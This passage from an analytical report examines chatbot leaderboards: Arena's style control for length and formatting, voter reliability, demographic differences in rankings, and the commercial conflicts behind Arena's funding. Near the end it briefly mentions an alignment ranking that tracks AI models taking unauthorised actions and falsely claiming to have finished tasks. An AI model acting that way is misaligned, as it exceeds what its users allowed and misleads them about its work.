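On this measure, a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then rescaled each feature so that one unit is a standard deviation, roughly the typical size of the difference between two answers.

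A single regression estimates the model scores and the style coefficients together. If two models meet many times and each tends to win when its answer is longer, the regression gives length a positive coefficient. A model that usually writes more than its opponents then needs a lower score to account for the same wins. The adjusted score estimates how the model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting. It assumes that extra length helps an answer equally on every prompt and with every voter.

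LMSYS published these coefficients in August 2024:

| What the fit adjusts for | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Length mattered most. If two models were otherwise equal, an answer one unit longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time, an advantage worth 43 points on Arena's scale. One extra unit of lists was worth about 5 points. Lists looked more important when LMSYS left length out of the analysis, because long answers tend to contain more lists.

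The adjustment moved several well-known models, both across all prompts and on the ones that LMSYS classed as hard:

| Model | Rank on all prompts, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
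| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Style control, which adjusts scores for length and formatting, began as an optional view. Arena now applies it to its main text ranking, and in July 2026 it published the unadjusted scores as well. Arena used the same technique in May 2026, when it added terms to the formula to correct two non-style biases it had found in battles drawn from direct chats.

People on other sites also choose longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a platform that interrupts people's ordinary chats to ask them to compare two answers. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on the raw votes and fourth after adjustment.

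Scale AI's users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but it also allows that slower models may write better answers in ways the measured features miss. Such unmeasured quality could also inflate the coefficients for length and formatting.

### Tone and emojis

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues at the platform, extended style control to emojis and tone. A Google model sorted chatbots' replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers, however, beat negative ones 65% of the time, and the team suspects this is because some users ask chatbots to insult them for fun.

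Emojis made almost no difference once the fit included tone, length and formatting. Their coefficient was −0.004, compared with 0.238 for length. Cheerful answers probably contain more emojis, so the tone terms may have captured part of any emoji effect. The coefficients for tone were also small, at 0.029 for very positive answers and −0.043 for negative ones. Much of the gap in the simple win rates therefore probably comes from other differences between the answers, such as length or which model wrote them.

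After this adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose. Meta had customised that version of Maverick to suit human preference, according to an LMArena statement that Willison (2025) reproduced.

The sample answers that LMArena published for each tone show how hard it is to separate tone from content. The "very negative" sample is a blunt but correct reply that nobody ever moved Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. The "negative" sample answers a puzzle about how many sisters a girl has if she has three brothers who each have two sisters. The chatbot says, a little snippily, that she has seven. The correct answer is one, so a voter who rejects the reply may be objecting to the arithmetic rather than the tone.

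### Bold text and varied vocabulary

Arena's analyses cover only a few surface features. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) measured many more on the French site compar:IA, where Zilinskas works. They took 137,293 French-language votes that named a winner and reconstructed the text each voter could see at the time, because 11% of the conversations continued after the vote. They then added measures of formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure to the Bradley-Terry formula for 116 models.

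The table below shows how much a difference of one standard deviation in each feature changed the odds of winning. The last column uses about 10,000 fewer votes because some measurements were missing.

| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
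| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

These are changes in odds, so they look larger than the corresponding changes in win rate. An 11% rise in the odds raises a 50% win rate to 52.6%, the expected win rate for a model with an 18-point lead on Arena's scale.

The estimates shrink from left to right because the features overlap. An answer with many headers usually has bold text and lists too, so the estimate for any one feature tested alone also reflects the others. Vocabulary variety, the share of different words within each stretch of 50, is nearly unrelated to total length. It was still clearly associated with winning when Zilinskas and colleagues left out names or common function words. They avoid calling it richness of language because a precise answer full of technical terms would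 also score highly. Readability made little difference.

Length looks less important in Zilinskas and colleagues' results than in LMSYS's, but the two sets of coefficients are not comparable. LMSYS used relative differences, while Zilinskas and colleagues used raw differences and included vocabulary measures that overlap with length. In their data, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among short answers but by only 6.3% among long ones. This pattern would fit voters who want a complete answer and gain little from further text, but it would also fit voters who dislike how very short replies look.

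The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 was 47th in the raw ranking on compar:IA's live site and first in the adjusted one, which uses the site's own version of style control.

GPT-5.3 may well deserve first place, but the best test would be whether adjusted rankings agree better with measures that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw and adjusted rankings with seven such measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad summary of models' benchmark results. Across the 38 models in both the rankings and the index, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with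 all seven measures, but every difference was within the margin of error. The full adjustment lowered it for six of the seven, which hints that it may remove some real quality along with the style.

So there is no evidence that adjustment brings this ranking closer to capability, and only weak evidence that it moves it further away. The comparison left out GPT-5.3 and one of the models that fell furthest on the live site, because Epoch's index had no exact match for them. The models compared differ widely in ability, so an adjustment could correct the order of the best few without much effect on the overall correlation.

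### Do voters reward wrong answers?

Surge AI claims that voters skim for two seconds and pick whatever looks impressive. It re-examined 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example from its post, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In another, the winning answer said Dorothy speaks a line in *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly said she speaks it when she arrives in Oz.

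The examples are real failures if Surge AI reports them accurately, but the 52% is hard to interpret because the post doesn't explain how Surge AI chose the 500 votes, who judged them, whether the judges knew the original result, or what counted as disagreement. The post also gives no timing data to support the two-second figure. Surge AI sells expert ratings of AI answers, which the post doesn't mention, so it stands to gain if developers stop trusting free votes.

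The treatment of ties could change what the 48% agreement between voters and Surge AI's judges means. If the sample of 500 votes contained no ties, they agreed about as often as they would by chance. But in the 2025 release that Jung and colleagues studied, voters named a winner in 72.5% of battles. If the same share of Surge AI's sample named a winner and its judges always picked one, every tie would count as a disagreement, and the judges would have agreed with about two thirds of the votes that named a winner.

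The founders' own check in 2024 looks far more favourable, with voters and Berkeley graduate students agreeing in 73% to 83% of cases. But LMSYS ran it on lopsided matches. Everyone preferred GPT-4-Turbo to its weaker opponents most of the time, and two people who both usually pick the same model will often agree by chance. Against Llama 2, voters chose GPT-4-Turbo in 81.2% of battles and the first student chose it in 89.4%. If their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would still agree in 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 74.6% of cases. The same calculation for each pair of judges, assuming no ties, gives:

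| Judges compared | Opponent | Actual agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and student 1 | Llama 2 | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Voters and student 2 | Llama 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Students with each other | Llama 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| Voters and student 1 | GPT-3.5 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| Voters and student 2 | GPT-3.5 | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| Students with each other | GPT-3.5 | 79.4% | 75.6% |

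Voters agreed with the students only five or six percentage points more often than chance would predict, so the check supports individual votes much less than the reported agreement rates suggest. The students agreed with each other only about seven points more often than chance. LMSYS attributes most of their disagreements to prompts with no single right answer.

Both results could be accurate. Many Arena battles are between models much closer in strength than GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and even careful judges often disagree when two answers are about equally good. Surge AI's judges also seem to have looked mainly for factual errors, while a voter might have good reasons to prefer an answer that contains one.

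Frequent disagreement does not by itself make a ranking wrong. If half of all voters clicked at random, a model that deserved to win 60% of its battles would win 55%, and with enough votes it would still rank first. Mistakes that consistently favor the same kind of answer, such as trusting long and confident ones, are worse because they can reverse the order, and more votes will not correct them. The founders' check was too small and lopsided to measure such a bias, and Surge AI's two examples can't show how common it is.

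Other evidence suggests that voters also respond to a model's ability. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), an economist's preliminary analysis of LMArena votes, found that the quality voters perceive in a model is strongly associated with its benchmark results. Voters' tastes differed mainly in style, including tone, formatting and wordiness. On compar:IA, the ranking still had a correlation of 0.70 with Epoch's index after the adjustment for formatting, so the votes must carry information about ability that formatting doesn't explain. Neither finding rules out factual errors in winning answers. In July 2026, Arena's *Product Changelog* announced a way of ranking models by factual accuracy as well as by human preference.

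### Does style mislead voters or help them?

In the log, longer answers win more often than the model scores predict. Length itself might impress voters, or the longer answers might include a step, a warning or an example that the shorter ones left out. The regression uses only the votes and the measured features, so it would produce the same coefficient in either case.

Whether style control makes the scores more accurate depends on why voters prefer longer answers. Suppose model A typically writes one unit more than model B and leads it by 43 points on the raw votes. With the 2024 coefficient, the adjustment makes them equal. This corrects an error if A's extra text is padding, but it underrates A if the extra text explains its reasoning and people find that useful. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, noting that working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and more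 likely to be right.

Refusals could also distort the length coefficient. They are usually short, and they lose because the person got no help. A fit that doesn't measure refusals will attribute some of those losses to brevity, and its adjustment for length will then give too much credit to concise models that do answer the question.

Comparing answers by the same model removes the differences between models, but it doesn't separate length from quality, because a model may write more when it has more to contribute.

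The French data contain hints that voters judge whether formatting suits the task, but also that they rely more on looks when they have less to go on. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on programming requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing tasks. Bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds when people voted after one question, but only 7.4% higher odds when they voted after several. Both patterns have other possible explanations, because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the tasks with simple keyword rules, and people who continue a conversation may differ from those who stop after one answer.

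An experiment could test whether formatting itself wins votes. Researchers would make two versions of one answer with identical wording, one plain and one with headers and bold text. They would show each voter one version at random beside the same rival answer. Any difference in win rate beyond random variation must then come from the formatting. Length is harder to isolate because adding words also changes the content. A test would need a padded version that repeats itself and another of equal length that adds useful detail.

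Such a result would not show whether formatting had misled voters, since bold text could win votes by making an answer easier to use. To find out, researchers could add factual errors to some versions and see whether formatting helps wrong answers beat correct ones. They could also test how well people understood what they had read.

In a 2024 post, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang announced LMSYS's plans for randomised trials of length and formatting. Arena's current copy of the post still lists the trials as future work, though a reposted article would not necessarily mention trials done since. Zilinskas and colleagues call for a similar experiment and predict that formatting will sway people more when they vote after a single question.

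Some of the formatting that voters reward plausibly does help them. A 2018 analysis pooled 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, of cues such as headings and emphasis in teaching materials. It found that these cues improved what people remembered and how well they applied it, and lowered the mental effort they reported. However, those studies tested people learning from a single set of materials, while leaderboard voters compare two answers. A bold heading that helps someone remember a correct explanation might also help them remember a wrong one.

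## Would other groups of people rank the models differently?

Arena's public records can't show how different kinds of people would rank the models. Two other platforms have data on who their voters are, and both have found differences between groups. Whether such differences would change a ranking depends on how strongly the groups disagree and how much the voters differ from the public.

### Same preferences, different voters

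Suppose AI enthusiasts choose model A over model B 60% of the time, while everyone else chooses A only 30% of the time. If 80% of a platform's voters are enthusiasts, A's win rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.60 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.54$$

which puts A about 28 points ahead on Arena's scale. If only 10% of the public are enthusiasts, A's win rate among the public is

$$0.1 \times 0.60 + 0.9 \times 0.30 = 0.33$$

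and A is about 123 points behind. A leads only when enthusiasts make up more than two thirds of the voters.

Weighting the two groups to match the public would correct this, but it would nearly double the margin of error, because nine tenths of the result would then depend on the fifth of voters who aren't enthusiasts.

A gap of 30 percentage points between the groups is large, but a much smaller one can reverse a close ranking. The October 2026 leader had an expected win rate of 52.6%. With the same 80% and 10% shares, the public's ranking would reverse if enthusiasts favoured the leader by about 4 percentage points more than other people did. Reversing a lead of 200 rating points would take a gap of about 37 percentage points.

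### HUMAINE and the effect of age

HUMAINE is a leaderboard from Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report how 23,404 people in the United States and Britain judged 28 models. All three work at Prolific, which benefits if developers decide they need recruited participants.

Prolific recruited participants from 22 groups in the US and UK: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. Participants earned £9 an hour. Each chose a topic and chatted with two unnamed models at once, sending every message to both. They had to complete at least three turns before judging, and the median conversation had six turns, compared with an average of 1.3 on Arena in January 2024. An AI model checked for lazy or repetitive messages,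 and anyone who received three warnings had to leave the study (fewer than 1.6% did).

Participants then picked a winner or declared a tie on each of five dimensions:

- task performance and reasoning
- communication style
- how smoothly the model adapted during the conversation
- trust, ethics and safety
- overall winner

The first four came from a pilot in which 514 people rated models on 30 qualities. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so Petrova and colleagues merged them.

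Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry formula to treat a tie as a separate outcome and to adjust each model's score for each age, ethnic and political group. They then weighted the groups to match census figures. The method adds these adjustments together, so it can miss a preference found only in a combination of groups, such as older people who vote Labour.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement by comparing each model's rank within a group with its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Some of this is chance, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores and could easily swap places. But chance should affect all three comparisons about equally, so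 it probably doesn't explain why the age figure is about twice the other two.

The groups also disagreed about which model ranked first. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in both countries.

Participants aged 55 and over also declared more ties for overall winner (12.5%) than those aged 18 to 34 (9.7%). The difference was larger for task performance, where ties rose with age from 32% to 39%. For communication style, ties stayed between 17% and 20% at every age. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people find it harder to tell models apart on usefulness. But participants chose their own topics, so older people may have asked questions that the models answered equally well.

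Ranks also depended on what participants were judging. xAI's Grok 3 came second for task performance and eighth for communication style. On trust, ethics and safety, participants declared a tie 65% of the time, perhaps because models seldom have a chance to do anything unsafe in an ordinary chat.

Petrova and colleagues did not compare their ranking with Arena's, but Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in both. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that it was the strongest model overall in Arena's votes from April to July 2025. The two groups of voters seem to have used the models quite differently. An AI classifier labelled 71.5% of HUMAINE's conversations as information seeking and only 2.4% as technical assistance, whereas programming and related subjects made up about 30% of Arena's prompts. The shared first place is therefore modest evidence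 that a strong model can appeal to different groups of people. The rankings may still differ further down, where scores are closer and voters' preferences could more easily change the order.

### SEAL Showdown's rankings by group

Scale AI's SEAL Showdown can also separate votes by group. Its voters are contributors on Outlier, a Scale platform for people who help train and test AI models. They can use leading models for free, and Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported that voting is voluntary and unpaid. Each person may have only one account.

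Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, contrasts these voters with the hobbyists on other leaderboards and calls the rankings "representative". The voters come from more than 100 countries, and few vote often. People with fewer than 20 comparisons account for 95.3% of the total. But their median age is 31, only 7.4% are 55 or over, and 5.1% have no education beyond high school. Scale AI says 88.6% have a college degree, although its definitions also count current students. People who sign up to work on AI training probably also know more about chatbots than most of the public.

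Scale verifies each contributor's country, age, language, education and profession, so it can rank the models using one group's votes at a time. Gu describes the early results without giving scores or margins of error. The table sets her results by continent beside each continent's share of users:

| Continent | Share of users | Models in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 32.3% | ChatGPT and Claude |
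| North America | 25.0% | ChatGPT and Claude |
| Europe | 20.4% | ChatGPT |
| South America | 11.6% | ChatGPT and Claude |
| Africa | 8.6% | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini |
| Oceania | 2.1% | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini |

Gemini shared first place only in Africa and Oceania, the two continents with the fewest users. Scale, like Arena, counts models as tied when their margins of error overlap, so Gemini may have tied there only because Scale had too few votes to separate the models, not because people there had different preferences.

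The results by age have the same weakness. ChatGPT and Claude tied for first among people aged 18 to 30, ChatGPT led among those aged 30 to 50, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tied for first among people over 50. HUMAINE gives some support to the result for people over 50, since Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better there with older people. Gu adds that Gemini did better with people who write in languages other than English.

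Scale has a commercial interest in these comparisons because it sells data and testing to AI developers. According to OODA Loop's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, Scale had lost notable customers and announced job cuts since receiving a $14.3 billion investment from Meta, and Showdown could help it gain influence. A leaderboard that splits its rankings by group gives Scale something to sell that Arena lacks. Showdown shows no obvious sign of favouring Meta, whose Llama 4 Maverick tied for last among the 13 models at launch. Scale promises not to share the votes behind the ranking, or any similar data less than 60 days old, but it can still sell similar data that is older.

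### What one score per model leaves out

A platform can rank models by group only if its operators know which groups matter. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single ranking can fail a large minority even if nobody has identified that minority.

In their example, 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In every pairing, the model that comes earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes, so Bradley-Terry ranks them from a to f. Someone who tries the top three will test a, b and c, which 40% of users consider the three worst models.

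Haghtalab and colleagues then describe a second population that produces the same win rate in every pairing, but in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c, so the top three serve this population well. No formula that uses only the overall win rates can tell the two populations apart, however many votes are collected. A platform would need several votes from each person to distinguish them, but Arena averages fewer than four per network address.

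They propose judging a ranking by a standard called local stability. For a top three, no more than a third of users may prefer the same omitted model to all three on the list. For a top five, the limit is a fifth. In the first population, a top three of a, b and c fails this test because 40% of users prefer f to all of them. Putting f in the top three would give those users their favourite.

To see whether Arena's ranking might fail too, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users from its 2025 votes. They took the 20 highest-ranked models and the 20 largest categories of prompt. For each category, they created a cluster of users whose preferences resembled that category's ranking. When users within a cluster were nearly alike, the Bradley-Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five. With more variation, it failed only for the top five. With high variation, it passed in every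 case, because no large group still shared a favourite.

Their alternative method builds the list in rounds, each time looking for models that suit users the earlier choices served badly. Its rankings passed every test in the simulation. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker. For a single list, it allows about 16 times the intended limit, so it rules out nothing when the list has 16 models or fewer. The method also has to choose which models each person compares, so it can't simply reuse Arena's existing votes.

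The simulation shows that Arena's ranking could leave out a sizeable group. It doesn't show that real people are being left out, because its clusters represent kinds of prompt, and someone who asks for both code and recipes could belong to two clusters.

### Choosing a mix of models

A maximal lottery gives each model a probability of being chosen instead of a rank. It sets the probabilities so that a model drawn at random wins at least half the time, on average, against any single opponent. If one model beats every other head to head, it gets 100%. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, each gets a third. Adding a copy of a model only splits that model's probability, so a developer can't gain by entering near-duplicates.

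Khalaf and colleagues point out that this rule can still neglect a minority, because it normally pools everyone's votes. In the enthusiast example, A wins 54% of the platform's votes, so the lottery always chooses A, even though A wins only 30% of the time among everyone else.

They propose a "robust lottery", which picks a model at random, with the odds set to make the worst result in any group as good as possible. In the enthusiast example, it would choose A one time in three and B two times in three. If a model facing itself counts as an even match, this mix wins at least 43% of the time against either model in either group. Always choosing A can win as little as 30% of the time, and always choosing B as little as 40%.

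Khalaf and colleagues tried the ordinary and robust lotteries on Arena votes for 23 models, grouped by whether the prompt was in English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. The ordinary lottery chose Gemini 2.5 Pro every time. The robust lottery divided its choices among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes set aside for testing, the robust lottery did better in the groups where the ordinary one was weakest and slightly worse in those where the ordinary one was strongest.

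Preferences did seem to vary with language. People writing in English preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while people writing in Chinese, Polish or Russian preferred Gemini. This fits Scale's finding about Gemini and languages other than English. But only 86 votes compared these two models, five of them in Chinese, and of the 253 possible pairs, this one showed the largest disagreement. Chance alone would probably produce some reversals like this.

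### When the models are closely related

A single score also predicts the wrong odds when two closely similar models are compared with each other. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes. Based on how the two models did against the same opponents, Meta's Llama 3 70B should have beaten the smaller Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of the votes that named a winner, but it won 64.7% of them.

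The same pattern held for related models in general. Bakshi and colleagues had to multiply the score gap between two versions of one model by 1.37 to match the votes between them. The multiplier was 1.26 for models of different sizes in the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same developer. At 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave similar but less certain results.

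Disagreement between voters is one possible explanation. Suppose some people like one developer's house style and others dislike it. When voters compare that developer's model with a rival's, these opposing preferences partly cancel out, which moves the result towards 50%. When they compare two of the developer's own models, both have the style, so they decide based on other differences. Individual voters might also find similar answers easier to compare, and Bakshi and colleagues can't separate the two explanations with Arena's data. If differing tastes are the cause, changing the voters should matter most in comparisons between developers.

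Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard. A developer using the published scores to compare its new model with its old one would usually identify the right winner, though the odds would be slightly wrong.

### How large are the differences?

HUMAINE's figure of 2.8 places is the best available indication of how much rankings differ between groups. If a group's ranking of the 28 models were unrelated to the overall ranking, the average shift would be about 9.3 places, so age groups disagreed noticeably but still shared much of the same order. Gemini 2.5 Pro also ranked first among Arena's voters, HUMAINE's recruited sample and, before Scale adjusted for style, Showdown's contributors.

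These differences are large enough to reorder models with similar scores, and among young Americans they changed which model ranked first. Neither platform reports a group that overturned the whole ranking. However, neither compares AI enthusiasts with people who rarely use chatbots, the comparison that matters most for Arena. Both also rely on people who signed up for online work, and weighting their votes by age or ethnicity can't show how people who would never sign up would vote.

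## Why do developers want a high rank?

At a Google event in May 2025, Demis Hassabis, who leads the company's AI research, announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in every category on LMArena. According to ZDNet Korea, this is typical of large developers, which tend to stress a new model's rank more than its technical performance.

The model did lead Arena's votes overall from April to July 2025. The claim that it led in every category may not have stayed true for long, because MiniMax-M1 came first in mathematics when Jung and colleagues sorted votes from the same months by topic.

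### Rank in launch announcements

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google "routinely" cite Arena rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026). The article gives no examples or counts, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

Some launches lead with other results. When the French company Mistral previewed its Large 4 model on 6 October 2026, it opened with coding, multi-step tasks and image understanding. It claimed that the model beat every open-weight model from the United States or Europe, and matched or beat all open models in cybersecurity, finance and law. None of these opening claims involved an Arena rank. When Mistral released the model's weights later that month, it again led with coding and security benchmarks.

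Mistral still got prominent coverage. Fortune put the coding and cyber defence claim in the headline of *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, where Nolan (2026) reported that Mistral was pitching the model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

A developer might leave out a model's rank for several reasons. Its customers may want a model that runs on their own servers and fixes code, and may not care which chatbot gives the nicer answer. The model may be too new to have enough votes for a score, or its rank may be unflattering. It is unclear which of these reasons applied when Mistral left out its rank, and one launch can't establish a trend.

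### Hind's account of ranking as marketing

*Gaming the Arena* (Hind, 2025) examines how public contests between models became part of the AI business. It is a "technography" of LMArena, a close description of the technology and how people use it.

According to Hind, people want an independent way to compare the models companies release, because new ones appear almost daily and industry now shapes AI research more than universities do. Arenas meet this need by presenting the comparison as a battle. Hind argues that arenas spread because of a "viral" desire for attention, both among AI specialists and outside the field, since companies need attention to expand and sell their products. Hind calls the ways developers use the contest to get attention "arena gaming".

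A ZDNet Korea article, which its partner outlet wrote with the help of two chatbots, describes the consequences that worry Hind. Small changes in rank can look like meaningful progress, which encourages developers to edge past the leader instead of building something more useful. A single number also leaves out the setting in which people will use a model. And collecting users' preferences becomes a goal in itself, much as circulation does for newspapers and audience size does for broadcasters.

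The October 2026 table fits the first of these worries. Google's model led by too little for any one user to notice, but only Google could announce that it had the top-ranked model.

A close description of one platform is good evidence of how a contest works and how companies talk about it, but much weaker evidence of their motives. To show that developers chase rank for attention, a researcher would need to see how they make decisions, for example through launch plans or interviews with the people who write the announcements. To show that chasing rank makes models less useful, the researcher would need to compare these developers with others who ignore the leaderboard.

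*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues more broadly that overselling the results of AI tests serves economic and political ends, misleads the public into seeing AI as more and more human-like, and makes the technology seem too complicated for outsiders to influence. It presents the motive as a plausible assumption and offers no direct evidence for it. The claim about outsiders also fits Arena poorly, since anyone can understand and cast a vote between two answers.

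### What a first place is worth

Press coverage is the easiest benefit to confirm. IT之家 publishes Arena's standings weekly, so a developer near the top gets news coverage even when it has launched nothing. Claims about larger effects are common but have less evidence behind them. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* describes the ranking as "influencing funding, launches, and PR cycles" without measuring any of these.

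The argument that rankings influence business customers comes mainly from Arena. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026) summarises the company's pitch that businesses spend millions on AI and have no reliable, independent way to compare models. Arena planned to add rankings for fields such as law and medicine, and to show speed and cost beside performance. The pitch reasonably describes what a buyer would want, but it doesn't show how many buyers consult the ranking or whether it changes what they choose.

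Developers seem willing to pay for results they can use at launch. Sacra's *Design Arena*, an investment research profile of another evaluation platform, estimates that the platform's annualized revenue had reached $60 million by July 2026. Most of the growth came from contracts with leading AI laboratories, which pay for private evaluations, preference data, diagnostic analysis and "launch-day benchmarking". Sacra doesn't separate the launch-day work from the rest, so the value of the publicity alone is unknown.

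A few people bet on the scores. Struct's *Will any AI model reach 1520 overall Arena score by June 30* lists a prediction market that paid out according to Arena's text scores without style control. Its 112 traders exchanged about $11,000, far too little to suggest that investors in general follow the ranking. A high rank may also help a laboratory's morale or hiring, but this is speculation.

There appears to be no published study of how rank affects a model's usage, its sales or its developer's share price. Comparing usage before and after a model reaches first place wouldn't settle the question, because a developer usually gets there by releasing a better model, which would attract customers anyway.

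Changes in Arena's own method would make a better test. In 2024, style control put Claude 3.5 Sonnet above GPT-4o-mini, though neither model had changed. If rank itself attracts users, Claude should have gained users relative to GPT-4o-mini once people saw the new order. Style control was then an optional view, so a later change to the main ranking would be more informative. Researchers could also study models that are almost tied for first place, where chance partly decides which one leads. If the leader consistently gained more users than the runner-up, its rank would be the likely cause.

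Anthropic's record suggests that a developer doesn't need a high rank to have a good reputation. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, Goedecke writes that public opinion about which models were strongest had differed from the leaderboard for at least a year, and cites Claude Sonnet as an example of a model line widely considered the best. Yet no Claude model made Arena's overall top 20 in mid-2025.

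### Arena's customers are the companies it ranks

Before the leaderboard had anything to sell, it depended on money from companies with a stake in its rankings. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekâ testlerinin kalbi şirketleşiyor*, a Turkish news report, lists earlier donations and grants from Google's data science platform Kaggle, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI company Together AI. Google's models were competing on the site at the time.

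When its founders formed a company in April 2025, Arena said it had not fully worked out a business model but expected AI companies to want "neutral and reliable evaluation services". It began selling these services that September. Customers get detailed analysis of how their models perform with Arena's users. Arena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with, and The Information also named Microsoft.

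Investors valued the company at $600 million in May 2025, according to unnamed sources cited in PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025). Its revenue and valuation have risen quickly since then. Arena announced the June 2026 revenue figure itself in *$100M in eight months*, and a HedgeCo news item, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), reported the October funding round.

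| Funding round | Amount raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | No paid service yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million (December 2025) |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Over $100 million (reached by June) |

Annualised revenue is the company's recent rate of sales projected over a year, so $100 million means about $8.3 million a month. The Next Web notes that customers pay for what they use, which makes the income less secure than subscriptions, because a laboratory that runs fewer tests one month may pay less that month.

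This gives Arena a reason to keep its largest customers happy. Voters pick the winners of battles, but Arena's staff write the rules that turn votes into scores, and those rules can change a model's rank substantially, as style control did with xAI's Grok-2-mini. Arena also decides which votes to discard and how often each model appears. A rule that improves the ranking could move a paying customer's model down from near the top.

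There is no good evidence that Arena has relaxed a rule for a customer. Anthropic had the second-placed model in October's text ranking, and neither LMArena nor The Information named it as a customer, although neither list claims to be complete. Both named OpenAI. Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones* reports that OpenAI models led Arena's newer, preliminary alignment ranking, which covers problems such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. OpenAI's models may well behave better on these measures, but a reader has to trust Arena's choice of what to count.

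In response, LMArena pledged in 2025 that it would "always be a neutral, open, community-driven space". It publishes its methodology, which it describes as transparent and open-source. It also has a commercial reason to be fair, because a ranking that appeared to be for sale would soon be worth little to anyone, including the companies at the top.

That reason is a good one, but it hasn't always been enough in other industries. Bond issuers pay agencies to rate their bonds, and those agencies also depend on their reputations, yet they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Outsiders can check Arena's formula because the code is open, but to check whether Arena applies its rules evenly, they would also need the votes, including the ones it threw out.

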